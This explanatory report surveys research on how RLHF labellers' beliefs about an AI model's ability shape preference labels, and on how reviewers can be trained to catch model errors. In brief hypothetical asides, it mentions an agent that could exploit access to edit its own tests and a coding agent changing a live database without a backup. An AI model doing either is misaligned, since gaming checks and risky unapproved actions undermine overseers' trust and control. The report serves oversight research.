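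A labeller who follows partial return counts only the rewards in the clip. One who follows regret judges each decision by A*, its advantage assuming that the agent follows a perfect policy afterwards. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a lottery. A labeller using partial return prefers winning to losing, while one using regret considers buying the ticket a mistake whether or not it wins. The belief-based model also judges decisions, but it replaces the perfect policy with π_belief, the policy that the labeller imagines the agent will follow.

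Dandekar and colleagues give the example of two clips of a car, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road well away from it. Both clips show safe driving. A perfect driver should take the cliff road because it is shorter. But a car that learns to prefer this road might fail to copy the clip exactly and go over the edge, or copy it well and make a mistake further on. If labellers choose the cliff road because they expect training to produce a perfect driver, and it produces an ordinary one, they have taught the car to take a road it can't drive safely.

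A simpler example gives numbers. A safe option is worth 0. A risky option leads to a second decision, worth +1 if the agent gets it right and −1 if it gets it wrong. The clips show only the first choice. A labeller who thinks the agent will succeed with probability q values the risky option at q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. With α = 5, the models give these predictions:

| Preference model | Value of risky option minus safe option | Chance of preferring the risky option |
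|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | 0.50 |
| Regret | 1 | 0.99 |
| Belief-based, labeller expects 90% success | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Belief-based, labeller expects 40% success | −0.2 | 0.27 |

The labellers in the last two rows want the same outcomes and see the same clips, and differ only in what they expect of the agent. If the agent will succeed 40% of the time, the optimists' labels teach it to take a gamble that loses 0.2 on average. If it will succeed 90% of the time, the pessimists' labels teach it to forgo an average gain of 0.8.

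Two optimists would agree on 96% of such pairs, compared with 61% for two pessimists. A company that judged labels by how often labellers agreed would trust the optimists more, even if they were wrong about the agent. Doubt about the agent's skill can change a labeller's choice between two clips because it counts against only one of them, while general suspicion counts against both.

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best agent training could produce from the available clips. If labels were unlimited and free of mistakes, and the agent could learn any policy, labellers should assume the agent is perfect. In practice, they would have to foresee the limits of training. Dandekar and colleagues use this ideal as a reference point for their theory and don't propose that anyone calculate it.

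Their Theorem 4.3 limits how much a departure from the ideal can cost:

J(actual labels) ≥ J(ideal labels) − δ/(1 − γ)

J is the trained agent's expected total reward, and δ is the labeller's error about the value of one action in one situation. The error can reduce the agent's reward by at most δ each time the agent reaches that situation. The factor 1/(1 − γ) covers the worst case, in which the agent is in that situation at every step, so the loss is at most 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99. An error too small to change which action the labeller ranks first causes no loss. When there are several errors, a refined version of the bound weights each by how often the agent reaches the situation it concerns.

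The proof assumes that labellers compare single steps and never contradict their own beliefs, and that the agent learns a separate choice for every situation. Language models do not learn each choice separately, since changing their behaviour on one prompt can change it on others. The bound is also loose. In the example above, a labeller who expects 90% success when the true rate is 40% misjudges the value of the risky option by 1, but the agent loses only 0.2.

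### Simulated labellers

Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated agent that crossed a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal worth 200 points, with two cliff squares worth −200 along the way. The agent moved at random some of the time, to represent any limit on its skill. Simulated labellers ranked 100 of its journeys using the belief-based formula and their own estimate of how often it moved at random. The table shows the average return after training.

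| Labeller's estimate of random moves | Truth: 0% | Truth: 10% | Truth: 30% | Truth: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents did best when labellers correctly estimated how often the agent moved at random. Labellers who assumed the clumsiest agent was perfect taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with labellers who thought it perfect than with those who judged it correctly. A larger error sometimes led to better results than a smaller one. For example, the perfect agent did better with an estimate of 50% than with an estimate of 30%.

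Averaged over the four agents, labellers who always assumed the agent was perfect produced a return of −0.37, and labellers whose beliefs were always accurate produced −0.42. This average weights the four agents equally, which is arbitrary. Still, the experiment supports a narrower conclusion than "accurate beliefs are best". Underestimating a capable agent lowered the return by between 4.4 and 6.2 points, while assuming that the clumsiest agent was perfect lowered it by about 1.1.

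### A test with human labellers

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's labels depend on what they expect of an agent, using clips from a driving simulator. They told all participants that the labels would help improve a self-driving car. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. A second group watched it drift across lanes and crash. A third saw no video. Of 259 people, 146 passed the attention checks, and the researchers randomly removed eight of those to leave 46 in each group.

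Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. One clip in each pair showed a faster manoeuvre that could go badly if the car performed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, more cautious driving. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in the first kind of clip and stayed behind in the second.

People who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than people who saw good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta, a measure of how much two groups overlap, was 0.31. Ignoring ties, a random person who saw the crash would prefer more cautious driving than a random person who saw good driving about 65% of the time. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either group.

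The videos also seem to have changed what people thought of the car. Before labelling, participants in the video groups wrote which skills it still needed. The language model GPT-4 scored these comments for how safe they made the car sound, and the scores were lower after the crash video. However, the crash video may have influenced labelling partly by making people think about danger in general. The analysis is also weaker because it left out 47% of the participants and used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. If the videos affected confidence, this filter could have distorted the comparison.

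The study is still good evidence that people's experience of an agent can change their preference labels by changing their beliefs about its ability. Unlike the experiments that primed people about an AI's motives, it did not vary what people thought the car was. The researchers also did not train a car on the labels, so the evidence that a wrong belief leads to worse behaviour comes only from the simulation.

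Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits or showing them samples of its current behaviour between rounds of training. They add that the samples must be representative, because a company could use hand-picked clips to steer the labels.

### What carries over to language models

No one in Dandekar and colleagues' experiments labelled a language model's output. In most RLHF for language models, people compare two finished answers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between preference models largely disappear in such single-step tasks. If nothing follows the answer, the labeller has no future behaviour to imagine, and all three formulas rank the answers the same way.

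The difference grows with the length of the task. Suppose the risky option in the earlier example leads to a series of steps, and the agent has to get every one right. One labeller thinks it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and another thinks 97%. With α still at 5, they would prefer the risky option with these probabilities:

| Steps still to come | Labeller expects 99% per step | Labeller expects 97% per step |
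|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.06 |

These two labellers give indistinguishable labels after one step but nearly opposite labels at 50 steps. Labellers who judge part of a coding agent's work can disagree for the same reason. They might see one run in which the agent changes a live database directly and another in which it makes a backup first. A labeller who expects the agent to make no mistakes will prefer the first run because it is further along.

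In this theory, whether labellers see the model as a text predictor, an agent or a person affects their labels only by changing what they expect it to do next. Two labellers who disagree about what the model is but predict the same behaviour would give the same labels. A labeller who sees it as an agent might rate a run differently from the others if the run ends with the model able to edit its own tests, because they expect it to exploit that access.

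Beliefs about a model's ability could still affect how labellers judge a single answer if they think about what rewarding it teaches the model. Suppose one answer gives the correct dose of a medicine from memory, and another tells the user to read the leaflet. The first is more useful, but rewarding it encourages the model to give doses from memory, which is good only if it usually gets them right. A labeller who sees the model as a text predictor might therefore choose the answer that refers the user to the leaflet. The formula for a single step does not account for how a label for one answer changes the model's answers to other questions.

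### What labellers think they are doing

The instructions given to labellers may affect whether such beliefs enter the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to get people to base their preferences on either partial return or regret. Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, and then compared pairs of short routes.

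In one experiment, the researchers displayed each route's partial return or regret beside it. People's choices shifted towards the measure they saw, although nobody had told them to use it. Showing these numbers requires knowing the true rewards, so the researchers also tried training. Two groups of 10 people learned to calculate one measure each, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs. Both groups followed their measure more closely than an untrained group did (p < 0.01).

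Training in one game did not always carry over to another. People who had learned partial return in the delivery game followed it more closely than an untrained group did in a new game about a spaceship. Training in regret produced no such improvement, and the people who received it reported more trouble staying focused. Regret is harder to calculate, and labellers in the spaceship game already tended towards it without training, so training had less room to help.

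The researchers also tested the effect of changing only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved labels slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on how closely people followed regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved labels towards regret, although the researchers had designed that question to encourage a different rule.

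These groups were small, but the results suggest that people think about what happens after a clip unless someone tells them not to. Asking labellers only about immediate outcomes should therefore make their beliefs about an agent's skill affect their answers less, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test this. The drawback is that labellers would then choose the cliff road because it is faster, even if they knew that the car drove poorly.

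Labellers also have beliefs about what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied these beliefs with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the split, neither gets anything. The 213 participants each responded to 24 offers, half supposedly from a person and half from an AI. About half the participants were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

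In one experiment, people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than other participants did (by about 0.36 standard deviations), even though this could cost them money. They responded to fairer offers as the others did. Whether an offer seemed to come from a person or an AI made no clear difference. Participants' beliefs about the purpose of their choices mattered more than their beliefs about their partner.

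A second experiment found the same change when the AI would play only with other people, so participants were not simply trying to get better offers later. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended the work to five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers in a later session, although they knew their answers would no longer be used for training.

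It is less clear that participants were trying to teach the AI. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), the AI learned how to respond to offers, so participants could gain by accepting low offers and teaching it to do the same. They rejected low offers anyway, which suggests that they followed intuition. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool similarly said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

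These experiments involved no preference labels for language models, and judging an offer of $2 is very different from comparing two chatbot answers. But paid labellers usually know they are training a model, so their labels may record what they think it should learn, which can differ from what they would want as users. This could improve the model if they are right, for example about fairness. The labels would then also depend on their beliefs about what the model can safely learn to do, as with the medicine dose.

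### Labellers who disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labellers often have no preference to report, although all these accounts assume that they have one. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that these answers can change almost at random when someone asks again.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. They compared ratings that the same person gave to very similar items on a 100-point scale, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. About 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One person rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of two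 requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, though the requests differed only in their technical wording.

The researchers examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the text was identical each time. They judged that in 57% of them, such as the greeting, the rater had no basis for a preference. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. A belief about the model could easily change such a judgement. For example, someone who had just heard that chatbots avoid controversy to please their makers might be more likely to see the answer as evasive.

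Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that such inconsistency is systematically biased towards permissive ratings, so it doesn't average out as random inconsistency partly would. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates nearly every request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look more reliable than lenient ones even if they don't think any harder. Removing inconsistent raters would then make the labels stricter without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

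They also found that raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency. They did not report what the raters believed about language models. Anyone measuring how such beliefs affect labels will need to show some items twice, because otherwise they can't tell whether a rater changed a label because of the belief or would have changed it anyway.

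## Whether reviewers can be taught more accurate beliefs

A company that thinks its raters misunderstand a model could warn them that the model makes mistakes, let them practise on known failures, or tell them where it usually goes wrong. The company could also change what raters see rather than what they believe, for instance by adding sources or a statement of the model's confidence. Each of these measures may help raters tell errors from correct answers, or may only make them more suspicious in general.

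### General warnings

Many chatbots display a warning that AI can make mistakes, which most people already know. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. In it, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2% said it never does.

Respondents also read sample notices and highlighted the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. In one notice, helpful marks outnumbered unhelpful ones by 1.5 to 1 for "AI can make mistakes" and by 4 to 1 for "Verify the results". These are preferences, so they don't show which phrase would lead more people to check. Some respondents also wanted to know how to verify the results.

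Some people who didn't check the AI's answers gave reasons that a general warning about AI mistakes doesn't address. One person trusted AI "because it has access to the entire internet". Someone who believes this can accept the warning and still not expect a mistake in the answer they are reading. Others checked at first but stopped as they got used to the tool, which looks like complacency.

Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. Studies that observed people found less checking. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people source links with half of a model's answers, and 61% of the participants never opened one. About a third of the people in Yazan and colleagues' study did not check ordinary websites either. These participants had less at stake than someone sending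 work to a client, so the gap doesn't prove that the survey respondents exaggerated. Still, a company shouldn't treat a rater's word as evidence of checking. About 11% of the survey respondents also said they checked when a result looked suspicious, which will miss any error that doesn't look suspicious.

Blanchard and colleagues describe three experiments on warnings and similar measures. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues discredited AI as a source before people read its false claims, which lowered their trust in AI generally but did not significantly reduce the influence of the claims. Bo and colleagues gave 400 people a model's advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting words where the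 model's uncertainty was high, and giving advice that only implied the answer. Each measure reduced over-reliance in some settings, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad.

This is unsurprising, since a general warning by itself can only move the criterion. It could raise sensitivity indirectly by getting people to look things up, but the medical students' behaviour gives little reason to expect that.

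### Practice with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared being told that a system can fail with seeing it fail. Twenty-four engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the fault. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, the aid missed two of ten faults for half of the students and none for the others.

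In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with faults the aid missed. The practised students also looked at more readings while the aid reported no problem, about 19 a minute compared with 14. But the other group learned quickly, and only 22% of them overlooked a later fault that the aid missed.

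Finally, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. About three-quarters of the students accepted it, and the two groups did equally badly. Practice with missed faults had taught students to watch for them, but not to question a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which practice with wrong diagnoses made students check diagnoses more carefully but not watch the system more closely between alarms. If raters learn in the same way, practice on invented citations may not help them notice an edited test.

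A larger experiment found that one failure could be enough. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 students work with a similar aid, which gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start. After 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave every student a wrong one. Of the students who had not seen the aid fail before, 20% accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5% of those who had. The 4.5% was two students. Both were in the group that had 20 correct diagnoses in between, but two students are too few to show that the lesson was wearing off.

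Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked at all the data they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw. A company that logged only which pages its raters opened would record such checks as complete.

These results conflict only partly with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Practice cut the targeted errors by roughly three-quarters in both experiments but did not eliminate them, and it had no effect on wrong diagnoses when students had practised only with missed faults.

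Neither experiment measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so we can't calculate their sensitivity. The extra readings they took suggest that practice did more than make them suspicious, since those readings could distinguish real faults from imaginary ones. But these students had spent hours learning to diagnose faults without the aid, and a rater who couldn't recognise a wrong answer even after looking closely would gain much less from practice.

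### Descriptions of where a model fails

Practice takes time, and a company that already knows a model's weaknesses could describe them to reviewers. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such descriptions with 225 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake, what satellite images showed, or which species of bird was in a photograph. Some worked alone, some saw a simulated AI's answers, and some saw the same answers plus notes on the AI's weaknesses.

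Each participant judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary ones, but on only 2 of the 5 in one weak group and 1 of the 5 in another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. When an item from a weak group came up, the participant saw a note such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

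The notes could have helped a great deal. Someone who rejected every answer with a note and accepted the rest would have caught 7 of the AI's 8 errors and wrongly rejected 3 of its 22 correct answers, for a sensitivity of about 2.25. Since a review is either fake or genuine, reversing the rejected answers would have left 26 of 30 correct, compared with 22 for accepting everything.

On the hotel reviews, the notes made no significant difference to accuracy in either group where the AI was weak. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people could not tell whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. On the satellite images, people were about 90% accurate by themselves and already corrected the AI's errors without help.

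The notes clearly helped with only one of the six weak groups, two similar species of woodpecker. On that group, people who saw the notes did better than people who saw only the AI's answers, but so did people who had no AI. The notes therefore seem to have undone the harm from the AI's wrong suggestions. They may have worked because they named the two species that the AI confused, so people knew what to compare.

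Overall, people with notes were more accurate than people without AI on the hotel reviews and the birds. They were not significantly more accurate on any task than people who had the AI without notes, though groups of about 25 are too small to reveal modest differences. Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to people relying more on the AI when there was no note, and the AI was usually right in those cases. That could also be valuable, because it means fewer false alarms. Blanchard and colleagues summarise the study as showing better error checking in all three domains, which is more than these results support.

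The notes did not change how much participants said they trusted the AI. Each note appeared beside the item it concerned, so participants did not have to remember anything. To test whether participants had acquired a better mental model, the researchers would have had to remove the notes and check whether they still treated reviews full of exclamation marks differently.

Few such tests have used language models. Cabrera's is the only experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' 2026 review in which users were told where a system tended to fail. None of the reviewed studies compared how people scrutinise different kinds of content.

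### Signals in the answer

A language model can have information about its own reliability that never reaches the reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information is lost in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. For multiple-choice questions, they took the model's confidence to be the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For short-answer questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". Participants saw only the question and the model's written explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

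The models' confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% or 60% of the time. On the usual assumptions, these rates correspond to a sensitivity of about 1.0 for the models and 0.3 for the people. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not detectably better than the rest at telling right answers from wrong ones.

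In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to write at different lengths. People's estimates closely followed the wording and rose with the length of the explanation. However, people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after a long explanation than after just "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

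The models had used all three wordings whatever their actual confidence, so the researchers simulated an honest model by keeping only the judgements in which the two happened to match. If p is the model's confidence, and θ₁ and θ₂ are two cut-off points, the rule was:

p ≤ θ₁ → "not sure"

θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂ → "somewhat sure"

p > θ₂ → "sure"

When explanations were worded to match a model's confidence, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with its usual explanations. Such wording can therefore raise sensitivity without teaching people anything about language models.

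However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. Across these experiments, when participants rejected the model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. Matched wording would therefore help raters who pass doubtful answers to an expert more than raters who have to correct the answers themselves.

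Companies also can't assume that a model's ordinary statements of confidence are this informative. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A model's claim to be sure is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where reviewers most need help.

Kim and colleagues tested signals that a reader can check. Like Chen and colleagues' later experiment, theirs used eight two-option questions and a fictitious model, Theta, that was right half the time. But in this experiment, Theta's answers came with an explanation, three source links, both or neither. In the table, disagreeing with a wrong answer counts as catching an error, and the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

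| Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | −0.33 | 0.61 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | −0.17 | 0.86 |
| Sources | 32% | 27% | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 23% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Some sensitivities are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations mainly raised the criterion, so people accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources raised sensitivity and barely changed the criterion, which is the effect a company would want from training.

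The sources seem to have helped most when participants opened them. Participants who did so caught 37% of wrong answers and raised false alarms on 18% of right ones. When participants had links but didn't open them, the rates were 24% and 25%. Participants chose when to click, so some of this difference may reflect care or prior knowledge. The links were also all real and mostly accurate. Invented or irrelevant links wouldn't help readers check an answer, and could make a wrong one look well supported.

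Whether to show an explanation alongside the sources depends on how harmful a missed error is. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and people respond at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 answers, people who saw only sources would catch about 16 of the 50 errors and reject about 253 correct answers. People who also saw explanations would catch about 12 errors and reject 191 correct answers. Without the explanations, people would catch four more errors but reject about 60 more correct answers.

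Contradictions were a useful sign of error in this experiment too. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of those for right answers did. For example, one of Theta's explanations put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of the contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent ones. However, the contradictory answers came from only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions did not indicate errors, so their usefulness as a warning sign can vary between models.

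### Whether better signals make better beliefs unnecessary

A sceptic could say that companies should improve what raters see and leave their beliefs alone. Sources and matched wording both raised sensitivity without any teaching. Where Cabrera and colleagues' notes worked, they didn't change anyone's stated trust in the AI. Changing a screen is also easier than changing what thousands of people think a language model is.

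A signal helps only a reviewer who knows what it means. Some of Kim and colleagues' participants saw links as a sign of quality in themselves, and 29 said they had gone against Theta because an answer had none. That rule would fail with a model that adds links to every answer. In a smaller study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Many believed that its explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one said it was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". A reviewer who believes this has a reason to open the source instead of relying on the explanation. The machine video that Chen and colleagues showed also changed how viewers used contradictions.

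The reply is right, but the knowledge reviewers need is quite narrow. To interpret "I am not sure" in a model's answer, a reviewer needs to know how often the model is wrong when it outputs those words. To use a link, they need to know that the page may not support the claim. Reviewers could learn either fact whether they see the model as a text predictor, an agent or a person. Their beliefs about what kind of thing the model is probably matter more when a signal is missing or unreliable.

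### What a company could justify doing

On this evidence, a company that trains raters should give them practice with feedback rather than spend much time on general warnings. It could collect outputs from its current model, have experts identify the wrong ones, and tell raters the correct verdict after each judgement. Practice with one kind of failure did not protect students against another, so the outputs should include every kind of error the company cares about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed that labellers can learn a rule for comparing outputs in a similar way, although the lesson did not always carry over to a new task.

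The practice set also needs plenty of correct outputs, including some that look suspicious. In Bahner and colleagues' training, the aid missed a fifth of the faults. A rater who came to expect a model to fail that often, when it is wrong only 3% of the time, would reject far too much good work.

Notes on a model's known weaknesses are easy enough to try, even though the evidence for them is mixed. They should appear beside the outputs they concern and specify what the rater should compare. "This model sometimes reports seconds as milliseconds, so check the units against the log" gives a rater a specific check to make, unlike "this model is 80% accurate on log files." Someone would have to retest the notes whenever the model changed.

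For factual answers, the company could require raters to open a source before giving a verdict, at least where a missed error would have serious consequences. Most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened one when it was optional, and Liao and Sundar's health-assistant study suggests that a required check is more effective than a warning icon. Raters can open a page without absorbing it, so the company would also need to occasionally include outputs with known errors to test whether raters catch them.

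Preference labels need more care because if raters favour answers with links or expressions of doubt, training may add these to answers that don't warrant them. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that something similar has already happened with explanations. People prefer long, detailed ones, and training on those preferences may have made models sound too convincing. A company could reduce the risk by showing an estimate of the model's confidence beside the two answers, outside the text that raters compare.

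Whichever of these it tries, the company should measure raters' catch rates and false-alarm rates on new outputs before and after the training. Ideally, some randomly chosen raters would start the training later than the rest. If the raters have only become more suspicious, the practice set probably needs more correct outputs.
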